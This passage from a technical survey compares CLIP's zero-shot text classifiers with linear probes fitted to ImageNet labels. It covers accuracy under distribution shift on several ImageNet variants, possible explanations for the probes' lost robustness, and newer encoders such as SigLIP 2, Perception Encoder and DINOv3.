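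A probe can also use features from an earlier layer. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of a large image encoder that Meta trained on image-text pairs in *Perception Encoder*. For several tasks, such as locating objects, the best features came from well before the last layer. The drop towards the end was smaller for tasks that resemble the encoder's training, and classification is close to the training task of matching images to short descriptions. The last layer is therefore a reasonable default for a probe on an encoder like CLIP, and it keeps the probe's features close to the text classifier's.

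### What all of ImageNet's labels buy

Radford and colleagues fitted a probe on ViT-L/14@336px to ImageNet's full training set.

| Head | ImageNet | V2 | R | ObjectNet | Sketch | A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 60.2 | 77.2 | 73.3 |
| Linear probe | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| Change | +9.2 | +5.8 | −4.7 | −3.8 | −2.8 | −1.9 | −1.5 |

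The probe makes 39% fewer errors than the text classifier on ImageNet, but 42% more on ImageNet-R. Radford and colleagues compare the probe's 9.2-point gain in ImageNet accuracy to about three years of progress on that benchmark, and find it surprising that average accuracy under distribution shift does not improve. They ask whether the probe exploits correlations found only in ImageNet, but say they have no confident answer.

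Even on ImageNetV2, the probe gains only half as much accuracy as an ordinary network would. By the published fit, an ordinary network that improved from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet would gain 11.6 points on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 therefore falls from 5.9 points to 0.1.

Most of CLIP's advantage over networks trained only on ImageNet remains after a linear probe is fitted to ImageNet labels. By the fit from Crabbé and colleagues, effective robustness averaged over the five shifted sets falls from about 38 points to 25, a loss of roughly a third. Radford and colleagues describe the robustness benefit as "almost entirely gone", which is right for ImageNetV2 but too strong for all five sets. Their wording comes from a comparison with the best earlier ImageNet models, some of which had extra training data. Wortsman and colleagues list two such models from the Noisy Student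 family, which learns from unlabelled images as well as ImageNet's labels. One scores 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted average, and the other scores 88.3% and 71.5%. The CLIP probe matches the second model's shifted accuracy and is far ahead of the first.

In the replication, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 85.2% on ImageNet and fell from 73.4% to 72.6% on the shifted average. Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other encoders. The table shows the change from replacing the original head with a probe.

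| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | ObjectNet | Sketch | A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | +8.6 | +5.3 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | +11.5 | +7.2 | −6.8 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 | −1.2 |
| ALIGN | +8.7 | +5.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | −2.9 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| ViT-H/14 trained on JFT | +11.1 | +9.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.2 |

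ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP but trained on different image-text pairs, shows the same pattern. The last encoder was trained on JFT, Google's labelled collection with about 18,000 classes, and has no text encoder. Wortsman and colleagues built its original head by matching 973 ImageNet classes to JFT classes by hand and reusing the JFT classifier's columns for those classes. Here the probe improves the shifted average, so fitting to ImageNet doesn't have to reduce it. But the average rises by only 2.2 points, compared with 11.1 on ImageNet, and most of that rise comes from ImageNetV2.

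A fully fitted probe is often the better classifier, despite its lower effective robustness. Suppose a user expects some images like ImageNet's validation set and the rest like the five shifted sets in equal shares. By the original figures, the probe is more accurate overall if at least 14% of the images are like the validation set. If the rest are all like ImageNet-R, the threshold is 34%.

Such comparisons can be distorted when the two heads use different class names. In the tables above, both heads use ImageNet's classes on every set. Wortsman and colleagues report much larger losses for a probe on two video datasets, from 95.9% to 86.5% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 95.8% to 66.5% on YTBB-Robust. Radford and colleagues saw no significant change there when both heads used ImageNet's classes, so the 29-point loss on YTBB-Robust is probably due mostly to class names that only the text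 classifier could use.

### From 1 to 128 images per class

Radford and colleagues also fitted probes on the same encoder to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 images per class. With few images, the probes had higher effective robustness than earlier ImageNet models. This advantage shrank as more labels raised ImageNet accuracy, and in their comparison it was mostly gone with the full training set. The text classifier was more robust than the probe fitted to 16 images per class, which matched its ImageNet accuracy.

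A linear probe needs more labeled images per class to match the text classifier on ImageNet than on most other datasets. Across the datasets Radford and colleagues tested, the median was 5.4 images per class, and the range was from less than 1 to 184. They suggest that a class name specifies the concept directly, whereas a few images are consistent with many concepts.

The few-shot curve appears only as a plot, but Zhou and colleagues give exact figures for smaller encoders in the CoOp paper. They used the same method to fit probes to 16 images per class. The results with ViT-B/16 were as follows.

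| Head | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written template | 66.73 | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 | 57.2 |
| 16-shot probe | 65.85 | 56.26 | 34.77 | 35.68 | 58.43 | 46.3 |
| Change | −0.88 | −4.57 | −11.38 | −12.09 | −15.53 | −10.9 |

The linear probe and the text classifier are within a point of each other on ImageNet, but the probe loses about a fifth of the text classifier's correct answers on ImageNet-R and about a quarter on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Replacing 1.3% of the text classifier's answers with random ones would lower its ImageNet accuracy to the probe's, but would reduce its accuracy on any shifted set by only about a point. The difference in ImageNet accuracy therefore explains almost none of the loss.

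The other three encoders give similar results. The probe is 1.9 to 2.5 points less accurate than the template on ImageNet and 10.6 to 12.4 points less accurate on the shifted average. The largest loss is 21 points, on ImageNet-R with ResNet-50.

The ViT-B/16 probe is 2.5 points behind the stronger 80-template ensemble on ImageNet and 13.1 points behind it on the average over the shifted datasets. CoOp with four context vectors, fitted to the same number of images as the probe, matches the ensemble on that average, so training on labels can't by itself explain the probe's large gap. A probe on ViT-B/16's unprojected features has 768 weights per class and only 16 images of that class to fit them to, while CoOp fits 2,048 parameters in total to all 16,000 images.

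### Two different failures

The 16-shot and full-data probes are both less robust than the text classifier, but they fail in different ways. The next table compares them on ViT-B/16. Wortsman and colleagues provide the figures for the full-data probe and for their 80-template text classifier.

| Head | Images per class | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
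| 80 templates | 0 | 68.4 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 59.6 |
| Probe | 16 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 58.4 | 46.3 |
| Probe | About 1,280 | 79.9 | 69.8 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 70.8 | 58.5 |

The few-shot probe has worse estimates of the columns of W. Training it on eighty times as many ImageNet photographs raises its accuracy by 14 points on ImageNet and by 12 on the average across the shifted test sets, including 12 points each on sketches and renditions. So more photographs also help with drawings, as long as the estimates of W are poor. This failure can be remedied with more labels or a method that needs fewer of them.

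With the full training set, most of that deficit disappears, but the probe now has a different one. It is 11.5 points ahead of the text classifier on ImageNet but 1.1 points behind on the shifted average. Its extra accuracy on ImageNet transfers partly to ImageNetV2 but not to the other shifted datasets. More ImageNet labels are unlikely to help much, since the probe was already trained on all 1.28 million.

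Effective robustness can hide this distinction. On ImageNetV2 it is about 7 points for the text classifier, 3.4 for the 16-shot probe and 1.2 for the full-data probe. By that measure the 16-shot probe looks better than the full-data probe, although it is less accurate on every set. The random-answer test settles which probe is better by making 17.6% of the full-data probe's answers random, which lowers its ImageNet accuracy to that of the 16-shot probe.

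| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-shot probe | 65.9 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| Full-data probe, 17.6% random answers | 65.9 | 57.5 | 38.7 | 38.3 | 58.4 |

The degraded full-data probe does at least as well as the few-shot probe on every set, so the few-shot probe's higher effective robustness is not a real advantage. The text classifier does have a real advantage by the same test, since degrading the full-data probe to 68.4% on ImageNet leaves it 3 points behind the text classifier on V2, 8 on Sketch, 10 on A and 17 on R. The two probes come from different papers and may use different feature layers, which could account for a point or two, but not for gaps this large.

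Separating the two failures also makes proposed remedies easier to judge. A method that improves a 16-shot probe on sketches may only be reducing noise in W and might do nothing for a probe with plenty of labels. A fair test of whether the method reduces the harm from fitting to ImageNet should therefore include the full training set.

### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

CLIP's best text classifier left a great deal of room for improvement on ImageNet, but newer ones leave less. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of image-text encoders from Google DeepMind, the largest of which scores 85.0% on ImageNet with a text classifier. The largest Perception Encoder, PE-G, scores 85.4%, the same as CLIP's linear probe trained on 1.28 million labels.

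| Head | ImageNet | V2 | R | ObjectNet | Sketch | A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, linear probe | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| PE-G, text classifier | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 88.2 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 86.8 |
| SigLIP 2 g/16, text classifier | 85.0 | 79.8 | 96.6 | 88.0 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 86.5 |

The 15-point difference on the shifted average comes from better encoders as well as different heads, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by fitting a probe. It does mean that a user can now get 85% on ImageNet without the losses CLIP's probe had on the shifted datasets.

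A probe fitted to ImageNet's training set raises PE-G's accuracy by 4.1 points to 89.5%, less than half of CLIP's gain of 9.2 points. Bolya and colleagues report this probe's accuracy only on ImageNet. PE-G's text classifier has an effective robustness of 4.4 points on ImageNetV2. Based on the baseline trend, the probe would have to raise ImageNetV2 accuracy from 80.2% to about 86% to keep that robustness, a larger gain than the one on ImageNet.

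With few labels, text classifiers still win on ImageNet. Tschannen and colleagues also fitted classifiers to ten images per class.

| SigLIP 2 encoder | Image width in pixels | Text classifier | 10-shot classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 256 | 74.0 | 66.6 | −7.4 |
| B/16 | 256 | 79.1 | 73.1 | −6.0 |
| B/16 | 512 | 81.2 | 75.2 | −6.0 |
| L/16 | 512 | 83.5 | 79.6 | −3.9 |
| g/16 | 384 | 85.0 | 82.5 | −2.5 |

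The difference shrinks as the encoder grows but hardly changes with resolution. A probe trained on ten images per class is more accurate when the encoder's features are better. But these results cover only ImageNet. In the CoOp paper, probes with a deficit of 1 or 2 points on ImageNet can have a deficit of more than 10 under distribution shift.

*DINOv3* (2025) provides the missing measurements by fitting probes to ImageNet on frozen encoders, including SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, and testing them on the shifted sets. The text classifiers' published accuracies come from different papers, so they can be subtracted from the prob
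es' accuracies only if the set-ups match.

Resolution is the smallest problem. *DINOv3* sets the image size so that each of these encoders receives 1,024 patches. PE-G's text classifier also receives 1,024, from 448-pixel images cut into 14-pixel squares, but the results above for SigLIP 2 g/16 use only 576. In three smaller SigLIP 2 encoders, going from 576 to 1,024 patches adds 0.2 to 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.2 to 0.7 on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so a mismatch of this size could hide or produce only a small difference.

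The features are harder to match. DINOv3's own probe uses the encoder's class token, an extra vector that collects information about the whole image. PE-G has no class token, and SigLIP 2 combines its patch vectors with an attention layer, so a probe on either one needs a different vector. A probe on PE-G before the final projection would use 1,536 features, while the text classifier uses 1,280. The choice of vector is open, and *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* reports probes both on the class token alone and on the class token joined to the average patch vector. Bolya and colleagues also report an attention probe, which reaches 89.8% on PE-G, but it learns how to combine the patches and so changes z as well as W.

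Zero-shot accuracy on ObjectNet also depends on which class names are used. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, Tschannen and colleagues report that the text classifier gets 55.3% on ObjectNet, while Wortsman and colleagues report 53.0% for the same model with ImageNet's names. The two papers report the same accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, to one decimal place. The 2.3-point difference on ObjectNet equals the gain Radford and colleagues got on their largest model by using ObjectNet's own names. The newer zero-shot figures for ObjectNet therefore probably include a gain from these names, which a probe fitted to ImageNet's classes can't use.

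The order of the encoders does carry over. With probes, PE is the most accurate on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, with DINOv3 close behind and SigLIP 2 third. PE-G's text classifier is also more accurate than SigLIP 2's, by 2.1 points on ImageNet-A and 0.2 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R and Sketch, DINOv3 is about level with the other two, although it was trained without captions. A probe can therefore do well on drawings even when its encoder has had no image-text training.

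The choice of encoder can also affect accuracy much more than the choice between a text classifier and a full-data probe. Replacing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, raises probe accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. Replacing CLIP's text classifier with a full-data probe lowers accuracy by 4.7, 2.8 and 3.8 points on the same sets. It is not yet known whether the drop is as large for PE-G or SigLIP 2. Finding out would require testing both heads on the same features, with the same image size and class names.

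## Why fitting to ImageNet labels costs robustness

Because the encoder is frozen, the difference that makes a fully fitted probe worse than the text classifier on sketches and paintings must be in W. The probe may rely on cues that predict the label only in ImageNet photographs, reproduce conventions and errors in ImageNet's labels, or set some of its weights from very little evidence. It may also lose information from the text encoder about how a class looks in other styles. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its shared space, which might contribute too. More than one of these explanations may hold, and some may describe the same change in W in different words.

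### How fitting moves the weights

For an image with features z and correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\ln p_y = -s_y + \ln\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}, \qquad s_k = w_k^\top z + b_k$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score s_k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. The derivative of s_k with respect to w_k is z. Multiplying the two, averaging over n training images and adding the L2 penalty gives

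$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_{ik}-\mathbf{1}[k=y_i]\big)\,z_i + 2\lambda w_k$$

A gradient step therefore adds the features of class k images to column k, with the most weight on images whose predicted probability for class k is low. It subtracts the features of other images in proportion to their predicted probability for class k. If W starts at zero, every column remains a weighted sum of training feature vectors.

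If a direction u is orthogonal to all the training features, the sum contributes nothing along u, so the weight along u keeps its starting value or shrinks to zero under the penalty. If sketches differed from one another mainly along such directions, a text classifier might detect differences that a probe would miss.

On ImageNet, trained and text classifiers can normally use the same directions in the embedding space, so access to different directions doesn't explain their difference in robustness. Any 512 linearly independent vectors span a 512-dimensional space, and even 16 images per class give 16,000 vectors. *DEFTS* (2026) does few-shot learning in the subspace spanned by the class names' text embeddings, but with 1,000 classes that subspace will normally be the whole space too. The classifiers can still differ in the size of their weights along directions in which photographs vary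 only a little.

### A probe that gains on photographs and loses on sketches

In this invented example, a head has to tell dogs from cats using two features, outline and fur texture. In photographs, dogs average (1, 0.5) and cats (−1, −0.5). Both features are normally distributed and independent within each class, with standard deviations of 1 for outline and 0.5 for texture. A positive score w·z means dog. With unlimited photographs and no penalty, logistic regression arrives at

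$$w = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \left(\frac{2\times 1}{1},\ \frac{2\times 0.5}{0.25}\right) = (2,\ 4)$$

where μ is the dogs' average and Σ the covariance matrix within a class, which here just holds the two variances. Dividing by the variance gives texture twice the weight of outline, although its average is half as large. Let the text classifier have weights of (1, 0.5), so that it relies mostly on outline. If dogs average m in some test set and the standard deviations there are σ₁ and σ₂, a head's accuracy is

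$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top m}{\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2+w_2^2\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution.

| Test images | Text classifier (1, 0.5) | Probe (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| Sketches, no texture at all | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sketches, texture unrelated to class | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| The same, with twice the spread in texture | 81.4% | 67.3% |

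The probe is the best possible classifier for these photographs, so more photographs wouldn't change it. It ties with the text classifier when texture is missing. It falls behind when texture varies for a different reason than in the photographs, such as how an artist shades a drawing, and the gap widens as that variation grows.

When W is zero, both classes have a probability of one half, and the first gradient step moves w in the direction (1, 0.5), which is exactly the text classifier's direction. The texture weight overtakes the outline weight only later. The loss is flatter in a direction with little variance, so gradient descent moves more slowly there. In this example, a probe stopped very early would do better on sketches than a finished one.

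### Robustness during fitting

Something similar happens in real training. Andreassen and colleagues took image classifiers that Google had pretrained on JFT, trained only a new last layer on ImageNet, and measured effective robustness after each pass over the data. It rose, peaked partway through, and had vanished on ImageNetV2 by the end. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error gave the same rise and fall. On CIFAR-10, six other networks pretrained on ImageNet showed about as much effective robustness when only the last layer was trained as when every layer was, so the effect doesn't require changes to the encoder. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

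Unlike in the two-feature example, accuracy on the shifted set kept rising in these experiments even as effective robustness fell. ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift, and most cues that work on ImageNet should work there too. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, the head still had some effective robustness at the end of training.

A peak in effective robustness partway through training doesn't prove that the half-trained head is the one to use. A head that starts near chance accuracy has almost no effective robustness at first, and mixing random answers into a good classifier can raise the measure.

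Andreassen and colleagues also compared individual predictions. Their standard ImageNet models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the validation images. A robust JFT model got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. They then counted how often a less accurate model is right where a more accurate one is wrong. This is rare among standard models and much more common for the robust ones. Once fully fitted to ImageNet, the JFT model looked like a standard model by this count. A CLIP probe also became more like the standard models but still differed somewhat from them, even though its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was close to zero. Fitting to ImageNet thus makes a head's mistakes more like those of other ImageNet models, as one would expect if they all learn the same cues or the same labelling habits.

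### Cues that work only in ImageNet photographs

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested the cue explanation most directly, in *From What to How*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features, a network that breaks each feature vector into a small number of active components. Many components correspond to something recognisable, such as a colour or a printed letter. They then looked for images that scored highly for a class they didn't belong to, and for components that made unusually large contributions to those scores.

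This search produced more than 220 sets of misleading images. The researchers also used 50 cues from an earlier study of harmful features in ImageNet, which may already be included in that total. For each set, they measured how often a classifier scored a true image of the class above a misleading one. Text classifiers did better than linear classifiers when the misleading images shared a spurious visual cue with the class, but much worse when the class name was ambiguous or the image contained writing. Better prompts helped with ambiguous names but made no measurable difference for spurious cues, so the text classifiers' advantage on those cues doesn't seem to come from careful wording.

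The 50 known cues came from a search for weaknesses of ImageNet-trained classifiers, which biases the test against a head fitted to ImageNet. The new cases have the opposite bias because they came from the text classifier's mistakes. The linear classifiers were also fitted to just 50 images per class, so some of their errors may come from noisy weights rather than a systematic preference for bad cues.

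A second experiment in the same paper shows more clearly that the head can cause the problem. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression head to features from a CLIP model for skin images, using 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions. A red tint made the head less likely to predict melanoma. When they reddened the test images, its accuracy on melanomas dropped from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

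They then estimated the direction in feature space that corresponds to redness, shifted each training vector by a random amount along it, and refitted the head. Reddening the images now lowered performance on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The encoder hadn't changed, so its features had always supported a better W. The experiment included no text classifier, though, and skin lesions are very different from ImageNet's sketches.

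Text classifiers also rely on spurious cues. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 scored 81.02% on ordinary pictures of fruit and 51.25% on pictures with altered colours. A yellow aubergine, for instance, shifted the model's prediction towards lemon. But the text classifier's cues come from the varied images and captions in CLIP's training data, and more of them seem to hold on sketches and paintings than the cues a probe learns from ImageNet.

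### Directions in which photographs hardly vary

Weights along low-variance directions can be wrong even when no cue is misleading. If the features barely vary along u, very different weights along u fit the training labels almost equally well, so the choice between them depends on chance variation in a small sample. *LE-GDA* (2026) describes this problem for Gaussian discriminant analysis, which computes W from class averages and the inverse covariance, as in the formula for the two-feature example. Estimating that inverse from a few high-dimensional feature vectors is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the result, so such methods shrink the estimate towards a simpler one.

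As a rough calculation, suppose the covariance is known exactly and only the class averages are estimated, from n images per class with d features. Errors in a class average then add noise with a standard deviation of roughly √(d/n) to that class's score. For 512 features, this is 5.7 at 16 images per class and 0.6 at 1,280. If the test images spread twice as widely as the training photographs in every direction, the noise doubles. A penalty on W reduces all these figures, but the calculation explains how a 16-shot probe can be tolerable on photographs and very poor on sketches.

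CLIP's features have many directions with little variance. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) computed the covariance of features of images from ImageNet and the web, averaged it with the covariance of caption features, and marked the directions below a sharp drop in variance. They found 21 such directions among the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/16 and 164 among the 768 of ViT-L/14.

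| Top-5 accuracy of the text classifier on ImageNet | All directions | Low-variance directions removed | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |

The text classifier evidently makes almost no use of these directions. A probe can put weight on them, which is risky because other images may vary more along them than ImageNet images do. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, the images that stood out most in the low-variance directions were related to Marvel films. They suggest this is because ImageNet is older than the films. They didn't fit any probes, so it is still an inference that real probes go wrong along these directions.

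Directions with less variance aren't always noise, either. *LiteEmbed* (2026) found that the direction of greatest variance in CLIP's text features separates broad categories, such as cats from cars, while the fourth separates similar breeds. A probe needs some of these finer directions to tell ImageNet's many dog breeds apart. But the fourth of several hundred directions still ranks near the top, so this finding hardly conflicts with treating the bottom 21 as noise.

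Learned prompts may also overfit to one dataset's biases. *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) measures how far prompt tuning pushes features out of the main directions of the pretrained model, and treats this drift as a warning of such overfitting.

Sampling noise shrinks as the number of labels grows, which distinguishes this explanation from the others. Going from 16 images per class to the full training set cuts the noise by an estimated factor of nine, yet the full-data probe still trails the text classifier on most of the shifted sets. Sampling noise therefore probably explains little of the remaining gap. A large weight on a low-variance feature, such as the weight of 4 on texture, can also be correct for photographs, in which case more photographs will not reduce it.

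### Labelling habits and errors

A probe trained on ImageNet's labels can learn their quirks, such as the kayaks in the "canoe" class and the mislabelled images in "polecat". This raises its accuracy on the validation set, where the same quirks recur. A zero-shot text classifier can't learn them because it isn't trained on the labels.

This explains why the gains of a full-data probe carry over to ImageNetV2 and not to the other sets. ImageNetV2 uses the same labelling instructions as ImageNet. The labels in ImageNet-Sketch come from searches for the class name, so they should follow the ordinary meaning of the word more closely, and a column of W adapted to kayaks may be a poor match for drawings of canoes.

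Labelling quirks are a less convincing explanation of the losses. Most of them concern classes that are easy to confuse, and ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 classes. If these were a random selection, a given look-alike would be among the options only a fifth of the time. Yet the probe on CLIP's best encoder loses more accuracy on ImageNet-R than on any other set, even though it can only confuse a class with the 199 others that remain. Labelling quirks probably inflate the gain on ImageNet more than they reduce accuracy on paintings. Refitting a probe to corrected training labels would show how much they matter, since nothing else about the head would have to change.

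### What the original head learned from broader data

A text classifier's columns come from an encoder trained on captions for hundreds of millions of pictures, while a probe's come only from ImageNet photographs. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical account of what captions could add. Suppose that trees in pictures labelled "tree" always have green leaves, and bare trees appear only in the background of pictures of wolves. The labels give a classifier no evidence that bare trees belong to the class "tree", but a caption that mentions both the wolf and the tree provides it.

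They also analyse a model much like the two-feature example, with a variable core feature and a steadier spurious one that nearly always agrees with the label in training. If the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, matching images to captions gives it about twice the weight of the spurious one. When the spurious feature stops being informative, the resulting classifier is at least 81% accurate, where the best possible is 85%, while supervised learning is at most two thirds accurate. As with the probe, supervised learning does better on data like the training set, at about 99% against 94%, but worse under the shift.

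Xue and colleagues argue that a linear classifier on CLIP's features has the same weakness as any other supervised learner. But the proof for supervised learning assumes that the number of input dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier trained on all of ImageNet with 512 CLIP features has about 2,500 images per feature, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it.

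Their experiment on frozen embeddings comes closer to the comparison of interest. They placed the same small network, with three layers, on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder and trained it with four different losses:

- CLIP's own matching loss, with a second small network on the frozen text encoder
- ordinary cross-entropy on labels
- SupCon, which pulls together images of the same class
- SimCLR, which pulls together altered versions of the same image and uses no labels

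Models trained with SupCon or SimCLR made predictions through a linear classifier fitted to labels afterward. The main comparison used about 297,000 captioned web images from 316 ImageNet classes, split 7 to 3 into training and validation sets. Eleven network widths, from 16 to 8,192, gave a range of accuracies for each loss.

At a given accuracy on the validation images, the networks trained with CLIP's loss did better on the shifted versions of ImageNet. Networks trained with the other three losses were almost equally robust to each other. SimCLR uses labels only to train the final linear classifier, so its result suggests that fitting this classifier to labels is enough to lose CLIP's advantage. When Xue and colleagues replaced the captions with bare class labels, robustness fell.

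Networks trained with CLIP's loss were less accurate on the validation images but about as accurate as the others on the shifted sets, so their advantage is in effective robustness, not raw accuracy. The loss is also not the only difference between the methods, because only CLIP's loss uses CLIP's text encoder, which already carries information from its original training. In addition, none of the networks were fitted to ImageNet itself.

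Models trained without text show a similar pattern, which limits how much of this can be due to language. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's and used a JFT classifier, trained on labelled images rather than text, on ImageNet without further training. It had about as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as zero-shot CLIP, though it was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet. A probe on a JFT encoder likewise gained far more on ImageNet than on the shifted sets. A probe therefore seems to discard what the original head learned from broader data, whether or not that data included text.

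A network can lose robustness even if it retains the old information. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 while continuing to show it ImageNet pictures. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without those pictures, but it kept no more effective robustness on the shifted version of CIFAR-10 than it did without them. A frozen encoder is an even clearer case because it forgets nothing, but the information it retains is useful only if it reaches W.

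### The gap between image and text embeddings

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) plots CLIP's image and text features for ImageNet and finds that they form two clearly separate cones. A probe's columns are weighted sums of image features, while a text classifier's columns lie in the text cone, so the gap between the cones might seem to explain why the two heads behave differently.

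The algebra is against it. If every text column is the sum of a shared gap vector g and a part t_k specific to the class, then

$$z^\top w_k = z^\top g + z^\top t_k$$

and the first term, like the shared part of a prompt template, can't change which class wins.

The modality gap can matter when something disturbs the columns unequally. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves that a larger gap makes retrieval less consistent under small changes to the embeddings, and presents a simple correction that improves consistency with almost no loss of accuracy. If anything, the gap should therefore make text classifiers more fragile. This evidence is indirect, because changes such as rounding and rephrased text are very different from a switch to pencil sketches. But there seems to be no evidence that the gap protects a text classifier from distribution shift.

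A related mechanism is more plausible and doesn't require a gap. If the average feature vector of sketches differs from that of photographs by a vector c, class k's score shifts by w_k·c on every sketch, and classes with a large w_k·c are predicted too often. This can happen to either head, and measuring w_k·c for both would show which one it hurts more.

### Why a probe still beats full fine-tuning

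A well-known theory that linear probes have good robustness appears to conflict with the claim that fitting to ImageNet labels reduces it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares a linear probe with fine-tuning, which updates the encoder and the head together.

Their model predicts a number from an input x as vᵀBx, where the matrix B plays the part of the encoder and v is the head. The input might have 10,000 dimensions, of which the training examples span 5,000, and B reduces it to 100 features. Fine-tuning then goes wrong in three steps:

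1. The gradient for B changes the features only for inputs within the span of the training examples.
2. The head adapts to these changed features.
3. Inputs outside the span still have their old features, or parts of them, which no longer suit the head.

A probe doesn't change the encoder B, so the features of all inputs stay compatible. Kumar and colleagues prove that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the ratio of the probe's error under shift to fine-tuning's approaches zero, no matter how early fine-tuning stops. The unseen directions in this theory are in the encoder's input space, not its feature space, so the theory is consistent with the earlier point that ImageNet's images span the whole feature space.

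In experiments on ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training set, compared with 82.9% for the probe. Under shift, the probe averaged 66.2% and fine-tuning 59.3%. The probe was less accurate than fine-tuning only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two sets most similar to their training data. Four of the ten shifts used CLIP's ViT-B/16 fitted to ImageNet, so their results can be compared with those Wortsman and colleagues report for the text classifier.

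| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, 80 templates | 68.4 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 59.6 |
| Linear probe | 79.7 | 69.7 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 70.6 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned network | 81.7 | 71.5 | 40.5 | 27.8 | 52.4 | 48.1 |

Fitting only the head lowers the shifted average by 1.5 points, and fitting the encoder as well lowers it by another 10. Kumar and colleagues explain the larger drop. Their model can't explain the smaller one, because it assumes that a single head v is correct for every distribution. Given perfect features and enough examples, a probe fitted to photographs would therefore learn v and also classify sketches correctly.

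The two-feature example violates this assumption. The best weights for its photographs are (2, 4), while sketches whose texture is unrelated to class need weight on outline alone. With CLIP, the text classifier does better on four shifted sets, so the best W for ImageNet isn't the best one available for sketches, renditions or ImageNet-A. Both results can be true if CLIP's features are worth preserving but no single linear head is optimal on every dataset.

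### Misleading cues or missing information

The two explanations that best fit a full-data probe are also the hardest to tell apart. In the two-feature example, the change from (1, 0.5) to (2, 4) could be described as gaining a photographic cue or as losing the original balance between outline and texture. Both explanations predict gains on ImageNet, smaller gains on ImageNetV2 and losses on drawings. The experiments with JFT and with different losses don't distinguish them, because the more robust head in each case differed in both the cues it had learned and the data it had learned them from.

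The melanoma experiment suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. One could find the directions that an ImageNet probe relies on much more than the text classifier does, randomise the training features along those directions, and refit the probe to the same photographs. If its accuracy on sketches and renditions then matched the text classifier's, misleading cues would be enough to explain the difference. If a gap remained, the probe would be missing something about those styles that it can't learn from ImageNet's photographs.

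## Keeping a trained classifier close to the text classifier

The text classifier's columns contain information that ImageNet's labels don't provide, whether an ImageNet probe picks up misleading cues or lacks information about other styles. Several methods therefore use labelled images to adjust W but limit how far it moves from the text columns. The simplest method, averaging the text classifier with a trained probe, has been hard to beat.

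### Six ways to limit the departure

The text classifier has a column t_k for each class k. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) observe that most methods of this kind start from the text classifier and have a setting that controls how far they move from it.

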